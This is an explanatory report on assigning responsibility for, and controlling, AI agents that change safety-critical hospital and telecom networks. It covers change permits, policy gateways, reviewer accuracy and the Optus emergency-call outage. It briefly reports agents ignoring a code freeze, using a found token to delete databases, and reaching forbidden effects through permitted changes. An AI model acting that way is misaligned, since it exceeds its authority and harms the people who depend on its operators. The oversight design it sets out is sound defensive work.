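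An AI agent does not fit neatly into these roles because the software firm sells it as a product, but it does the work of a maintenance contractor. If the parties treat it only as a product, the network provider may regard a bad change as the software firm's responsibility. It is safer to treat every change the agent makes as the provider's own, while the software firm keeps a product supplier's duties for the agent's design.

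#### An earlier American framework

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a voluntary framework of responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* lists five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. DHS intended to keep the framework up to date, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024).

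Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* records that DHS ended all advisory committee memberships on 20 January 2025. In March, DHS announced that it was closing the advisory board that had developed the framework. The framework's five-way division is still a reasonable checklist, but an infrastructure owner should not treat it as current policy.

### What an agent supplier should disclose

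An agent needs an equivalent of the documents that accompany a monitor.

| A monitor's documents cover | An agent's documents should cover |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Tasks and types of network the supplier tested, and whether any of them carried medical devices |
| Foreseeable misuse | Goals, instructions and permissions that have led to harmful changes |
| Network conditions required | The least access the agent needs, and whether it must stay connected to the supplier's cloud |
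| Hazards in normal use and after a fault | Harmful actions seen in testing or at other customers, and what the agent does when data or its model is unavailable |
| Version and security features | The model and where it runs, the instructions, tools and stored notes, and the notice given before any of them changes |
| No close equivalent | Which limits the software enforces, and which the model has only been told to follow |
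| No close equivalent | What the agent records about its actions, and who can read or alter those records |

Much of this follows what CISA and its partners tell infrastructure owners to demand. They want contracts to require details of AI features, an inventory of software components, and information on where the models run. They also want owners to control when AI features are switched on or off. A supplier that finds signs its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell its customers, much as a manufacturer warns about a device already in use, because a fault discovered at one hospital may exist at every other customer.

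A customer's own rules need similar care. For example, a network provider might write "never lower the priority of clinical traffic" into the agent's instructions. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) uses the term "rule debt" for what builds up when organizations move such rules out of properly managed systems and into agents' instructions. The customer usually remains responsible for the rules and has to keep them correct. Suppliers can reduce that work by providing a register of instructions, a history of changes to them, logs of the agent's behaviour and a place to test new rules.

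Disclosure may not be enough, because a supplier may withhold details for commercial reasons or send a 200-page document that doesn't help the hospital. The hospital should ask for two or three pages covering the information in the table, with a named contact for questions. If the supplier cannot say which limits the software enforces, the hospital should assume that the software enforces none.

### A responsibility agreement for the hospital

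The table below is a draft responsibility agreement for the fictional hospital. Each duty has one owner, and "management" means the hospital's top management.

| Duty | Owner | Information owed | Who accepts the residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the longest acceptable alarm delay and list all clinical systems on the Wi-Fi | Hospital's risk manager | The limit, the list and the settings that protect alarms, to the network provider before the agent starts and before any new device connects | Management |
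| Make monitors that work under the stated network conditions | Monitor manufacturer | Those conditions, how monitors resend alarms, known hazards and firmware changes, to the hospital | Manufacturer for the device, management for using it on shared Wi-Fi |
| Prevent the agent's changes from delaying alarms | Network provider | The agent's permissions and a record of its changes, to the risk manager | Management |
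| Cancel passwords and tokens that nobody needs | Hospital's IT department | A list of those still valid, to the risk manager every month | Management |
| Test each new version of the agent and keep it within its disclosed limits | Software firm | The disclosure document, and 30 days' notice of changes to the model, tools or built-in instructions, to the provider and the hospital | Network provider for faults in its service, management for risk to patients |
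| Keep the chosen model version available and report newly found weaknesses | AI laboratory | Weaknesses and withdrawal dates, to the software firm, which passes them on | Software firm |
| Keep patients safe when alarms fail | Hospital's head of nursing | Reports of late or missing alarms, to the provider and the manufacturer | Management |

Management accepts most of the residual risk because most of it falls on patients. If management considers a risk too high, it can refuse the agent access to the relevant setting. The risk manager should describe each residual risk in a short statement, such as "about once a year, an alarm may arrive more than 30 seconds late", so that management has enough information to make a real choice.

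If the first duty had been in force on the night of the late alarm, the provider would have known that the top queue carried alarms. The third duty would have required the provider to act on that, probably by removing the agent's access to that rule. Neither duty requires anyone to foresee the failed video call.

The AI laboratory is unlikely to sign an agreement with a single hospital, but the software firm can write the laboratory's duties into its own licence for the model and promise the hospital that it has done so. If the laboratory refuses, the software firm should tell the hospital which duties the laboratory would not accept, so that management can decide whether to go ahead without them.

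The other suppliers may resist too. Reed and colleagues expect providers to avoid contractual promises about agents because the main risk, an unexpected action, is hard to predict. A software firm cannot honestly promise that its agent will never make a harmful change, so the hospital will get further by asking for things the firm can control, such as 30 days' notice of a new model and an accurate list of permissions.

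Before signing, the parties can test the draft against specific events. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes RACI charts that have a row for each scenario and assign duties partly according to its risk. One row for the hospital might be "the agent wants to change priorities on a ward with monitors", and another "the software firm releases an urgent security update at night". The second would show that the draft's 30 days' notice is far too long for an urgent update, so the agreement needs an exception with its own approver.

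### When the hospital is one customer among thousands

Suppose the hospital starts monitoring patients at home, and their alarms travel over a public mobile network. The mobile operator owns the network and runs its own agent. The hospital is one of its 5,000 business customers and has no right to forbid a change. If the agent makes 300 changes a day, warning every customer about every change would mean 1.5 million notices a day, which nobody would read. Negotiating 5,000 separate agreements is hardly more realistic.

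The control rule assigns the risk to the mobile operator, and the knowledge rule assigns it to the hospital. Under the cost rule, the answer depends on the precaution. Protecting alarm traffic across the whole network may be cheap per customer but not worth doing for one hospital. It may be cheaper for the hospital to buy monitors that can switch to a second operator's network. The same problem arises when the hospital's monitoring software runs in a cloud provider's remote data centre.

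#### Published safety conditions

The operator could publish one set of conditions for all customers with safety-critical services. For example, the operator might promise to deliver 99.99% of messages in an alarm class within two seconds, to keep its agent away from the settings for that class, and to give two weeks' notice of planned work. Each hospital could then compare these promises with what its monitors need. Adding a customer costs little, and the operator does not need to know what customers use the network for.

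The operator's terms must cover delays as well as outages. A common promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, and an alarm that arrives 90 seconds late over a working connection may not count as an outage. CISA and its partners say cloud providers should document their AI-specific security obligations. Safety conditions would fit well in the same document. But the operator writes its own terms and has little reason to promise much unless customers or a regulator press it to.

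#### Registers of critical dependents

A register would list which connections carry safety-critical traffic and how much delay each can tolerate. The operator's systems could check it automatically before an agent changes anything that affects those connections. Electricity network companies in Britain already keep a Priority Services Register, which includes people who rely on medical equipment at home.

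Such a register supplies the information the fictional network provider lacked, but it relies on hospitals to keep their entries current. Many customers would also like to count as critical. If all 5,000 register, the operator can no longer use the entries to choose between them, so someone independent has to check the claims. The register would be valuable to an attacker because it shows where an outage would hurt people. It can also miss indirect dependence. If a hospital buys monitoring from a company that rents computing from a cloud provider, the cloud provider knows only the monitoring company.

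#### Regulation

A regulator can change suppliers' contracts without regulating the suppliers directly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires banks and other firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led suppliers to offer standard terms for financial customers. This reduced the need for each firm to negotiate its own terms.

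A health regulator could similarly require hospitals to send alarms only over services with published delay limits and notice of changes. But hospitals are less lucrative customers than banks, and a mobile operator might decline to serve them on those terms. Hospitals would have more influence if they bought together. Reed and colleagues think even official guidance on what to ask for would help, because suppliers would find it harder to refuse. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to regulated firms, funded their research, but their argument for bringing suppliers within regulation does not obviously favour the company.

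The UK went further for finance in 2025 with a regime for critical third parties that lets regulators oversee designated suppliers directly. This approach suits infrastructure whose failure would affect many organizations at once, but it requires legislation and expert staff.

Published conditions are the best starting point because they cover every customer at low cost. A register is worth adding for the few connections where a short delay could kill someone. Neither is dependable if the operator can weaken it at will, so regulation has to support both. Until regulation does, the hospital owns the risk of relying on the network. It should send urgent alarms over the network only if patients would still be safe when the connection fails.

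### Whether a single owner lets suppliers escape

Critics of this approach can argue that naming one accountable owner gives everyone else an excuse. If the hospital answers for late alarms, the software firm has less reason to spend money on a safer agent. The economic theory behind the cost rule supports this concern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law and warns that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party with nothing to lose will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to blame, while the designer of the faulty memory system behind the error is not.

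Some writers would accept much of that outcome. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the agent, standing in for its designer, responsible for protecting users from harm, but gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. Once the user has agreed to the terms, the provider remains responsible mainly for serious bugs and for delivering what it advertised. This approach is simple and discourages careless use, but it assumes that users understand what they are agreeing to. The fictional hospital never agreed to the software firm's terms and may not have known that its contractor used an agent.

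The objection is convincing against a single owner for everything but weaker against one owner for each risk, because the software firm then has duties of its own that it can fail to perform. *Delegation Rights* outlines such a division. The agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the agent's authorized scope, missing logs and misleading claims about compliance. The platform is responsible for negligence in its basic security, and the account holder for malicious instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. In the PocketOS case, the agent's supplier would have had to explain why its agent used a token it happened to find, and Railway would still have had to explain its instant deletions.

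If several owners shared one duty, each could again assume that another was checking the alarms. The better safeguard is to attach consequences to each supplier's own duties. For instance, if the software firm changes the model without notice, the contract could require the firm to pay for retesting and let the hospital suspend the agent immediately. Naming the network provider as owner of the late-alarm risk also doesn't have to settle who compensates a patient. If the provider relied on a false disclosure, it should be able to recover its losses from the firm that made the disclosure.

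A hospital with little bargaining power may still end up with an agreement that gives its suppliers only trivial duties. It can check quickly by reading down the owner column and asking what each company would lose by doing nothing. If the software firm would lose nothing, the hospital has taken on the firm's risks as well as its own, and should give the agent less access accordingly.

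## Deciding which changes an agent may make alone

The draft agreement requires the network provider to stop its agent's changes from delaying alarms, but it doesn't specify which changes the agent may make without asking. A person could approve all 300 changes each day, but that would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. The medical standard's change permit falls between requiring approval for every change and requiring it for none. A hospital can adapt the permit to an agent, provided that technical controls enforce it and the hospital knows which parts of its network patients depend on.

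### Change management in the medical standard

The 2010 edition links two processes for managing changes. Change-release management ensures that people assess, approve, carry out and review every change in a controlled way, and track it until it is live. Configuration management keeps an accurate record of the network's components and settings, including their versions. In the IEC's definitions, each process supplies information to the other. An assessor needs to know the network's current setup, and each change makes the record out of date. When an agent changes something every five minutes, only software can keep that record current.

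The hospital also has to decide how much risk management a proposed change needs, which the self-assessment guide in the IEC 80001 series treats as a separate process. If a change permit covers the change, staff can make it within the permit's limits. If not, and the change could introduce a new risk, the hospital starts a project with its own plan and risk analysis. Before the change goes live, the risk manager considers the remaining risk alongside other recent and pending changes, since two changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

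A permit therefore results from a risk analysis and doesn't replace one. Cooper and colleagues call the use of permits "managing the mundane". The IEC's step-by-step guide has an annex on analysing small changes, which can be used for changes that have no permit but hardly justify a project.

IT staff at Virginia Tech can make a "routine change" whenever they need to, because approving the written procedure once authorises every later use. The procedure must have minimal observable impact on dependent systems and users, and its assessed risk must be low or moderate. This works because the procedure is the same every time. An agent works out its own steps, so its approval has to specify which results are acceptable.

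### A permit written for an agent

Here is an invented permit for the fictional hospital.

| Part of the permit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of change | Move one office access point to another radio channel |
| Systems excluded | Access points that carry clinical traffic, and any close enough to interfere with them |
| Limits | Approved channels only, one access point per floor at a time, 20 changes a day |
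| Test before | No clinical device has used this access point in the past 30 days |
| Test after | Within two minutes, a test alarm from the nearest ward arrives in under five seconds |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the agent, the network equipment or the clinical systems change |
| Signed by | Hospital's risk manager, once the network provider has shown that its controls enforce the limits |

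Software can check every entry except the signature. A permit to "improve call quality" would be far too broad because it states a goal and would have allowed the edit that delayed the alarms.

Limits also have to account for changes that add up. An agent allowed to lower an access point's power by one decibel at a time could lower it by ten decibels in an hour, leaving a tenth of the original power. The permit should instead limit how far the power can move from an approved starting point, for example to three decibels, however many steps the agent takes.

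The fictional agent tested its work by measuring call quality again. The permit's test uses an alarm instead, because it has to measure something patients need.

The risk manager, not the provider, signs to confirm that the remaining risk is within the hospital's criteria. In *Risikomanagement für medizinische Netzwerke in der Intensiv- und Notfallmedizin*, a 2013 position paper for German intensive-care and engineering societies, Ahlbrandt, Röhrig and colleagues call for a separate risk analysis, with separate criteria, for each of the three key properties. This matters because a permit to install security patches automatically could easily meet the criteria for security but not those for safety.

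### The FDA's plan for future changes

Medical device makers have a similar problem. A company whose software detects abnormal heart rhythms may want to retrain it every year, but a significant change normally needs the FDA's permission. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

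- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same. The maker cannot release a version under the plan if it fails the tests, and generally needs new authorization to change the plan.

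| | Change permit | FDA plan | Permit for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | Hospital staff or a supplier | Device manufacturer | Network provider |
| Who authorises it | Hospital | FDA | Hospital's risk manager |
| What it allows | A type of change to the medical IT-network | Listed changes to one device | Listed changes to listed parts of the network |
| Who makes each change | Staff or a contractor | Manufacturer | Agent |
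| What happens to other changes | New risk analysis | Usually a new application, if significant | Human approval or refusal |

An FDA plan would not cover the fictional network agent, because ordinary network-management software is not a medical device. A plan for a monitor also doesn't show whether an update suits a particular hospital. For example, if the new version sends heart traces twice as often, the hospital still has to check whether its Wi-Fi can carry them.

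Hospitals should copy the FDA's requirement that pass marks be set in advance, because a provider that chooses its test after seeing the results can nearly always pass. Assessing all the permitted changes together is also worth copying. But the review of individual changes has to differ from the FDA's, because a manufacturer releases a few versions a year and can write a report on each, whereas an agent's tests have to run automatically.

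### Mapping what depends on each component

The accuracy of the permit's exclusions depends on how well the hospital knows which clinical services use each part of the network. A dependency map records this, and is easiest to build starting from the clinical end. For bedside alarms, staff would follow an alarm from the monitor through the access point, switches and priority rules to the central station and the nurses' handsets. They would then add services that the alarm relies on but doesn't pass through, such as the server that gives each monitor its network address. Finally, they would reverse the map to list the clinical services that a change to each component could affect.

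Manufacturers' documents are a good source for the network services a device requires, especially if they follow the template in the IEC's 2021 edition, which has an entry for them. Recordings of network traffic show what devices use in practice. Both can miss a connection that matters only occasionally, such as the link to a backup central station.

Some dangers come from equipment that a device doesn't need. Ahlbrandt and colleagues describe a ventilator that switched itself off without an alarm. An information system requested data from it at regular intervals, and each request used up more of the ventilator's memory until its software crashed. In another incident, a faulty router sent out continuous traffic that disrupted medical devices on the same network. In a third, a worm infected the central patient-monitoring stations during maintenance on an image archive. A map should therefore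 include both what a device needs and whatever can reach it.

A complete map of a large hospital's network may be impractical. Ahlbrandt and colleagues consider it unrealistic, perhaps impossible, to apply the standard to a whole hospital network at once. They recommend dividing the network into areas, naming a person responsible for each, and then deciding which areas need risk management. They warn that expensive devices often serve several clinical processes, so a team that studies only one process may underestimate the risk. This gradual approach is safe only if the agent treats unmapped areas as clinical until someone has checked them.

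The hospital can estimate how much its map leaves out by having staff walk around the wards, pick 50 connected devices at random, and trace each one's connection. The sample has to come from the wards because one drawn from the map would include only connections already on it. If staff find 45 of the 50 connections on the map, the map misses an estimated 10%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. A hospital that relies heavily on its map should therefore check more devices.

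### Sorting the changes

With a map and some permits, the hospital can sort changes into three classes.

| Class | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | A current permit covers the change | Change an office access point's channel, restart an access point in the car park |
| Approval required | The change could affect a clinical service, or no permit covers it | Update firmware on a ward's access points, change anything in an unmapped area |
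| Forbidden | The change would weaken a protection for patients or the controls on the agent | Edit the rule that protects alarms, switch off change records, widen the agent's own access |

The agent can't make forbidden changes, but people still can through the hospital's normal process. By default, the agent must get approval for any change that fits none of the examples.

Emory University's *Change Management Process Guidelines* include simple tests for borderline cases. A change involving more than one team has a minimum risk level, and one that could disrupt all network connectivity is a Level 1 risk. Changes that involve the university's healthcare arm need approval from that arm's change board. This is a good model for the fictional hospital because people who know the clinical systems make the decision.

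Other rules at Emory University transfer less well. Emory tells staff to avoid changes between 7 am and 9 pm on weekdays. This protects office work, but wards often have fewer staff at night to notice a missing alarm. Emory also requires whoever makes a change to be present the next day. An agent's changes need an equivalent, such as a named engineer on duty.

Official guidance is only a starting point for the middle class of changes. The Five Eyes agencies want people to approve actions where errors could have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes their examples as "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". These don't include changes to traffic priority, so the hospital has to use its dependency map to find which of those changes need approval.

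### Enforcing the limits outside the agent

If the provider only puts the permits into the agent's instructions, the agent may not follow them. Replit's agent deleted the database even though it had been told about a freeze. In risk management for medical devices, safety built into the design comes first, protective measures come second, and information and warnings, the category an instruction to an agent belongs in, come last.

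A stronger arrangement is to keep the passwords for the network equipment away from the agent. A separate program, called a policy gateway, holds the passwords and checks each change the agent proposes against the permits and the map. It carries out permitted changes, refuses forbidden ones and passes the rest to a reviewer. The network provider can run the gateway, but the hospital should approve any change to its rules, and the agent must not be able to edit the gateway.

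The gateway has to check the result of a command as well as its wording. For instance, one edit to a shared template can alter every access point in the hospital, even though the command names a single file. Comparing the complete settings before and after the edit would reveal this.

An agent can also cause a forbidden result through permitted changes. For example, an agent barred from lowering the priority of alarms might limit the speed of the network segment that carries them, which has much the same effect. Nobody can list every such change in advance, so the test alarm is needed even when the gateway works perfectly.

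Before relying on the gateway, the provider should try some forbidden changes with the agent's own access and confirm that they fail. It should test every route into the equipment, because Railway had prevented instant deletions through its website but not through its API.

Firm limits can also reduce requests for approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to approved files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The company was promoting its own feature, and fewer requests help only if the limits are sound.

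### What 300 changes a day add up to

A worked example shows how much the map and the reviewer each matter. Its rates are all illustrative, and a hospital should replace them with its own.

Assume that 2% of the agent's 300 daily changes, or 6, touch clinical systems. Assume also that 1 change in 500 is faulty, and that clinical changes are neither better nor worse than the rest. If nobody reviews them, the number of faulty changes that reach clinical systems each year is

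6 × 365 ÷ 500 ≈ 4.4

If a reviewer sees all six and catches 90% of the faults, 0.44 a year get through, or about one every 27 months.

Now suppose the map misses a tenth of the clinical links. A tenth of the clinical changes then look like ordinary ones and go ahead without review, which lets through 0.44 faults a year. The reviewer also misses a tenth of the remaining 3.9, which adds 0.39. The total is about 0.83, so a modest gap in the map nearly doubles the number of faults. In general, the number that get through is

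F × (1 − c × k)

where F is the number of faults without review, c is the share the reviewer catches, and k is the share of clinical links on the map.

| Arrangement | Faulty clinical changes a year | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 4.4 | None |
| Review clinical changes, catch 90%, complete map | 0.44 | 1.5 hours |
| The same, but the map misses a tenth | 0.83 | 1.4 hours |
| The same incomplete map, catch 70% | 1.6 | 1.4 hours |
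| Review all 300 changes, catch 50% | 2.2 | 15 hours |

The review times assume 15 minutes per change when people review only clinical changes, and three minutes per change when they review everything. Reviewing everything takes 15 hours a day, seven days a week, which is nearly three full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. Reviewing only the six clinical changes costs much less, but some of them will come at night, so either a reviewer is on call or those changes wait until morning.

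The one advantage of reviewing everything is that no clinical change can skip review because of a gap in the map. It would do better than selective review with the incomplete map if the hurried reviewers caught more than 81% of faults, which seems unlikely at three minutes per review. A reviewer who doesn't know that alarms depend on a rule will probably approve an edit to it, so the same gap can let faults through under either arrangement.

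These averages don't capture all of the danger. An agent that misunderstands a setting may repeat the mistake on 40 access points in one night, so an average of 0.83 faults a year could mean several years with few or none, then many at once. The example also counts all faults equally, although a brief delay on one ward is much less serious than silence on ten.

### How well people catch errors

The 90% catch rate is probably optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right answer 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

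Rare faults are particularly easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task like airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At the fictional hospital, a reviewer of clinical changes would see a real fault about once every 83 days.

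People are more likely to dismiss requests that come often. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of the alerts were unimportant and most of the requests were probably fine, so neither result proves carelessness. But reviewers who should approve nearly every request get little practice at rejecting them.

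None of these studies tested network engineers, whose catch rate could be higher or lower. The hospital can measure its reviewer's rate by adding one deliberately faulty proposal each working day. The gateway blocks these proposals even if the reviewer approves them. After three months, the reviewer has seen about 60, and catching 54 of them would support the 90% figure. Airports similarly test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Seeing faults more often should also improve the reviewer's attention.

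The request should list the clinical services that the change could affect, taken from the map rather than the agent's explanation. The provider also shouldn't judge reviewers by how many requests they clear, because that rewards quick approval.

### How reliable the agents are

The fault rate of 1 in 500 is harder to check against published research. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 94 IT tasks from researchers led by IBM. Agents using the leading models of the time resolved 13.8% of its incidents, which involved finding and repairing faults in running systems, and 25.2% of its security and compliance tasks. *NetArena* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates new network problems and runs the agents' commands in a simulated network. On large, realistic problems, agents averaged between 13% and 38%.

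AI models have improved greatly since those tests, so the scores are a poor guide to an agent on sale in late 2026. They also measure whether an agent completed its task, not whether it acted safely. An agent that fails to repair a fault may do no harm, but the fictional agent repaired the video call and delayed the alarms. *NetArena* comes closer to what a hospital needs because it scores safety and speed separately from correctness.

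The network provider therefore needs its own figures. It could build a copy of the hospital's network with simulated monitors, give the agent past faults to repair, and count how often the agent's changes delay an alarm.

If an agent makes *n* independent changes without a fault, the provider can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 500 therefore takes about 1,500 faultless changes. At six clinical changes a day, that would take 250 days on the live network, but a simulation could run them much faster.

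By this measure, the provider's four weeks of review before the late alarm proved very little. Even if the review had covered every clinical change, it would have covered only 168. At a fault rate of 1 in 500, there is a 71% chance that all 168 would have been sound.

### When the model or the network changes

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the software firm switches to a new AI model, the provider has to repeat the tests before the permits apply to the new version. Sending every change for approval in the meantime would bring back the 15 hours of daily review, so it is better to keep the old version running until the new one passes. The 30 days' notice in the draft agreement makes this possible. The provider can then restore permits one type at a time, starting with the changes least likely to affect patients.

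Edits to the agent's instructions or tools should also trigger a retest. The provider can run fewer tests after a small edit, but should always include those that measure alarm delay.

Changes to the hospital can invalidate a permit even if the agent stays the same. For example, an office access point becomes a clinical one when the hospital turns the office into a treatment room. Staff should update the map before they connect a device, and the gateway should read the map directly so that new exclusions take effect immediately.

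Map entries can also go out of date. Ahlbrandt and colleagues recommend that hospitals and manufacturers exchange information continuously, in a defined format and with a maximum time between updates. A hospital could similarly treat any part of its map that nobody has confirmed for six months as unmapped. The agent would then need approval for changes in that area, which would give the provider a reason to press for an update.

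### Approval or permission in advance

Mandatory approval works best for actions that are rare and obviously drastic. If PocketOS's agent had asked whether it could delete the company's database, almost anyone would have refused. A reviewer doesn't need a map or special training to recognise that kind of mistake, and the request is unusual enough to attract attention.

Approval works much less well for frequent changes that look harmless. The fictional provider approved every priority change for four weeks without learning that alarms shared the queue. Requiring approval for longer would not have revealed this.

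Permitting changes in advance lets the hospital, the provider and the manufacturer think them through carefully together, and it holds the hundredth change to the same standard as the first. But a mistake in the permit recurs every time the agent uses it. The provider will also want wider permits, because each one saves it money, and a risk manager who has seen no problems for a year may find it hard to refuse. Expiry dates help, because the provider must then justify each permit again with recent test results.

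On balance, permits are better for frequent changes whose results software can test, and approval is better for unusual or clinical changes. For settings that directly protect alarms, a ban is safer than either because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. It also causes little disruption, since people rarely need to change those settings.

This arrangement takes staff time that some hospitals cannot spare. Such a hospital could start with permits for the three or four most common types of change and require approval for the rest. If it cannot maintain a map or confirm that the gateway works, the agent should only recommend changes in buildings with monitored patients, and the provider's engineers should make them.

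## Watching, stopping and undoing an agent's changes

Even with permits and a reviewer, some faulty changes will reach clinical systems. The harm each one does depends largely on how long it stays in place. Once a change is live, someone has to watch the service that patients depend on and, if it degrades, halt the agent, restore the earlier settings and warn the people affected.

The 2010 medical standard has a clause on event management, which the IEC defines as capturing, assessing and managing anything that might harm the network's operation. But a network can operate well by most measures while alarms arrive late. A failure of this kind at the Australian phone company Optus lasted almost 14 hours in September 2025. People made the change that caused it, without an AI agent.

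### How Optus lost emergency calls

Optus had hired Nokia to run much of its network and asked it to upgrade 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's commentary on the independent review that Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott. The 16th blocked calls to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number, across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.

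According to an account of Schott's review republished by TelSoc, a telecoms society, earlier upgrades of this type had left the surrounding equipment running, but an Optus engineer chose to isolate it "to err on the side of caution". This meant locking a gateway that carried calls, which is safe only if someone diverts the calls first. Optus's request to Nokia did not clearly mention diversion. Nokia picked a procedure from 2022 that left out this step, and three reviewers did not notice. Nokia then told Optus that work would start that night and went ahead without a reply.

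Ordinary calls soon went through another gateway, but only 150 of 605 emergency call attempts connected, including 66 through rival networks. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that Optus has linked two deaths to the outage and that coroners are still investigating.

The times below come from TelSoc's account, except the last three, which are from DITRDCSA's *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary inquiry. DITRDCSA is the federal department that oversees communications.

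| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September, shortly after midnight | Nokia locks the gateway without diverting calls |
| Minutes later | Nokia dismisses a first alert as part of the planned work |
| About half an hour after that | After a second alert, Optus asks whether the firewall work is the cause, but nobody investigates |
| After the change | Staff run checks and overlook a rising rate of failed calls |
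| 10:13 am to 2:11 pm | Five customers report that they cannot reach Triple Zero, and Optus escalates none of the reports |
| 1:31 pm | South Australia's ambulance service alerts Optus, which then tests emergency calls |
| 1:51 pm | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 pm | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |
| 2:45 pm | Optus notifies the department |
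| 2:52 pm | Optus says the problem is over and may have affected up to 10 calls |
| 19 September, about 3:30 pm | The department learns the full scale |

Optus took about 13 hours to recognise the problem, 49 minutes to order the repair and a few minutes to make it, so faster rollback would have helped very little.

The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duties to connect emergency calls and carry them to the right place. The court has yet to decide the case, so the detailed findings so far come mainly from Schott's review.

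### Why the failed calls went unnoticed

Telstra, a rival phone company, answers all Triple Zero calls before passing them to the emergency services. The calls blocked in the Optus outage never reached Telstra's systems. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports Telstra as saying that those systems worked as intended and showed no failed calls.

In iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, Optus chief executive Stephen Rue said the company did not specifically monitor whether its network was carrying emergency calls. The review found that Triple Zero monitoring relied on national totals, which hid the regional failure.

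Call counts by region would have made the loss clear. The 605 attempts averaged about 43 an hour, and about 11 of those connected. If calls normally arrived at random at a steady 43 an hour, chance alone would produce an hour with 11 or fewer less than once in 100 million hours. Call volume falls at night, so the company would need a separate baseline for each hour, but a loss of three quarters of the calls should still have been obvious by morning.

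Schott found at least ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the work was correctly following a procedure that three colleagues had approved, and that alerts during an upgrade are often ambiguous. The commentary goes too far in saying that staff followed the process exactly, because some engineers skipped planning meetings and a newer procedure was available. But it is right that the review doesn't explain why Nokia chose the older procedure. Telling staff to take more care would therefore be a weak remedy. It would be more reliable to have a fixed rule that any alert during a change pauses the work until someone has tested emergency calls.

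### What an agent would have changed

An agent could have prevented several of these failures and made others more likely.

| What went wrong | How an agent could prevent it | How an agent could make it likelier |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer added an isolation step that six similar upgrades had not used | Compare the plan with earlier jobs and query the difference | Agents choose their own steps, so reviewers get used to unusual plans |
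| Nokia used an old procedure | Find the newer one used at the same site weeks earlier | The agent may retrieve any old document that nobody has removed |
| Three reviewers missed the absent diversion | Check that every plan diverts calls before locking a gateway | Reviewing agents built on the same model may miss the same things |
| Staff blamed alerts on planned work | Investigate every alert at any hour | Frequent changes mean there is always some work to blame |
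| Staff overlooked rising failures | Compare failure rates before and after each change | The agent may check only what it set out to improve |
| Nobody escalated customers' reports | Match similar complaints within minutes | A chatbot could follow the same unsuitable script as the call centre |

The alerts are the biggest concern for the fictional hospital. Its agent makes a change about every five minutes, so every alert comes soon after a change. An engineer who accepted "that's just the maintenance" could dismiss every alert.

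Some of the preventive steps don't need AI. A simple software rule that refuses to lock a gateway while calls are still heading for it would probably have prevented the outage. An infrastructure owner should add such rules before paying for an agent to watch other agents.

### The duties Australia assigned afterwards

Optus decided to bring the work it had outsourced to Nokia back in-house sooner than planned, according to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*. This removes one boundary between companies, but Optus's own staff also missed warnings.

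The government assigned duties more widely. Since 31 October 2025, a Triple Zero Custodian within DITRDCSA has had a legal role overseeing the whole emergency call system, from the caller's phone to the emergency services. In its first progress report, the Triple Zero Custodian (2026) says it gave phone companies a protocol for reporting failed emergency calls and asked how they test their networks before and after changes. The Custodian cannot enforce anything and has to refer cases to ACMA, according to Bird & Bird's *Spotlight on Australia's outages and emergency call services regulation*.

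Since 1 November 2025, ACMA has also required phone companies to test that emergency calls get through, including over another company's network, and to share information about outages with specified bodies. A revised industry code, registered by ACMA (2025), requires thorough testing of any change that may affect emergency calls. ACMA's *Telcos required to publish outage registers from 30 June* (2026) describes a further duty to publish each outage's times, area, cause and estimated number of affected services.

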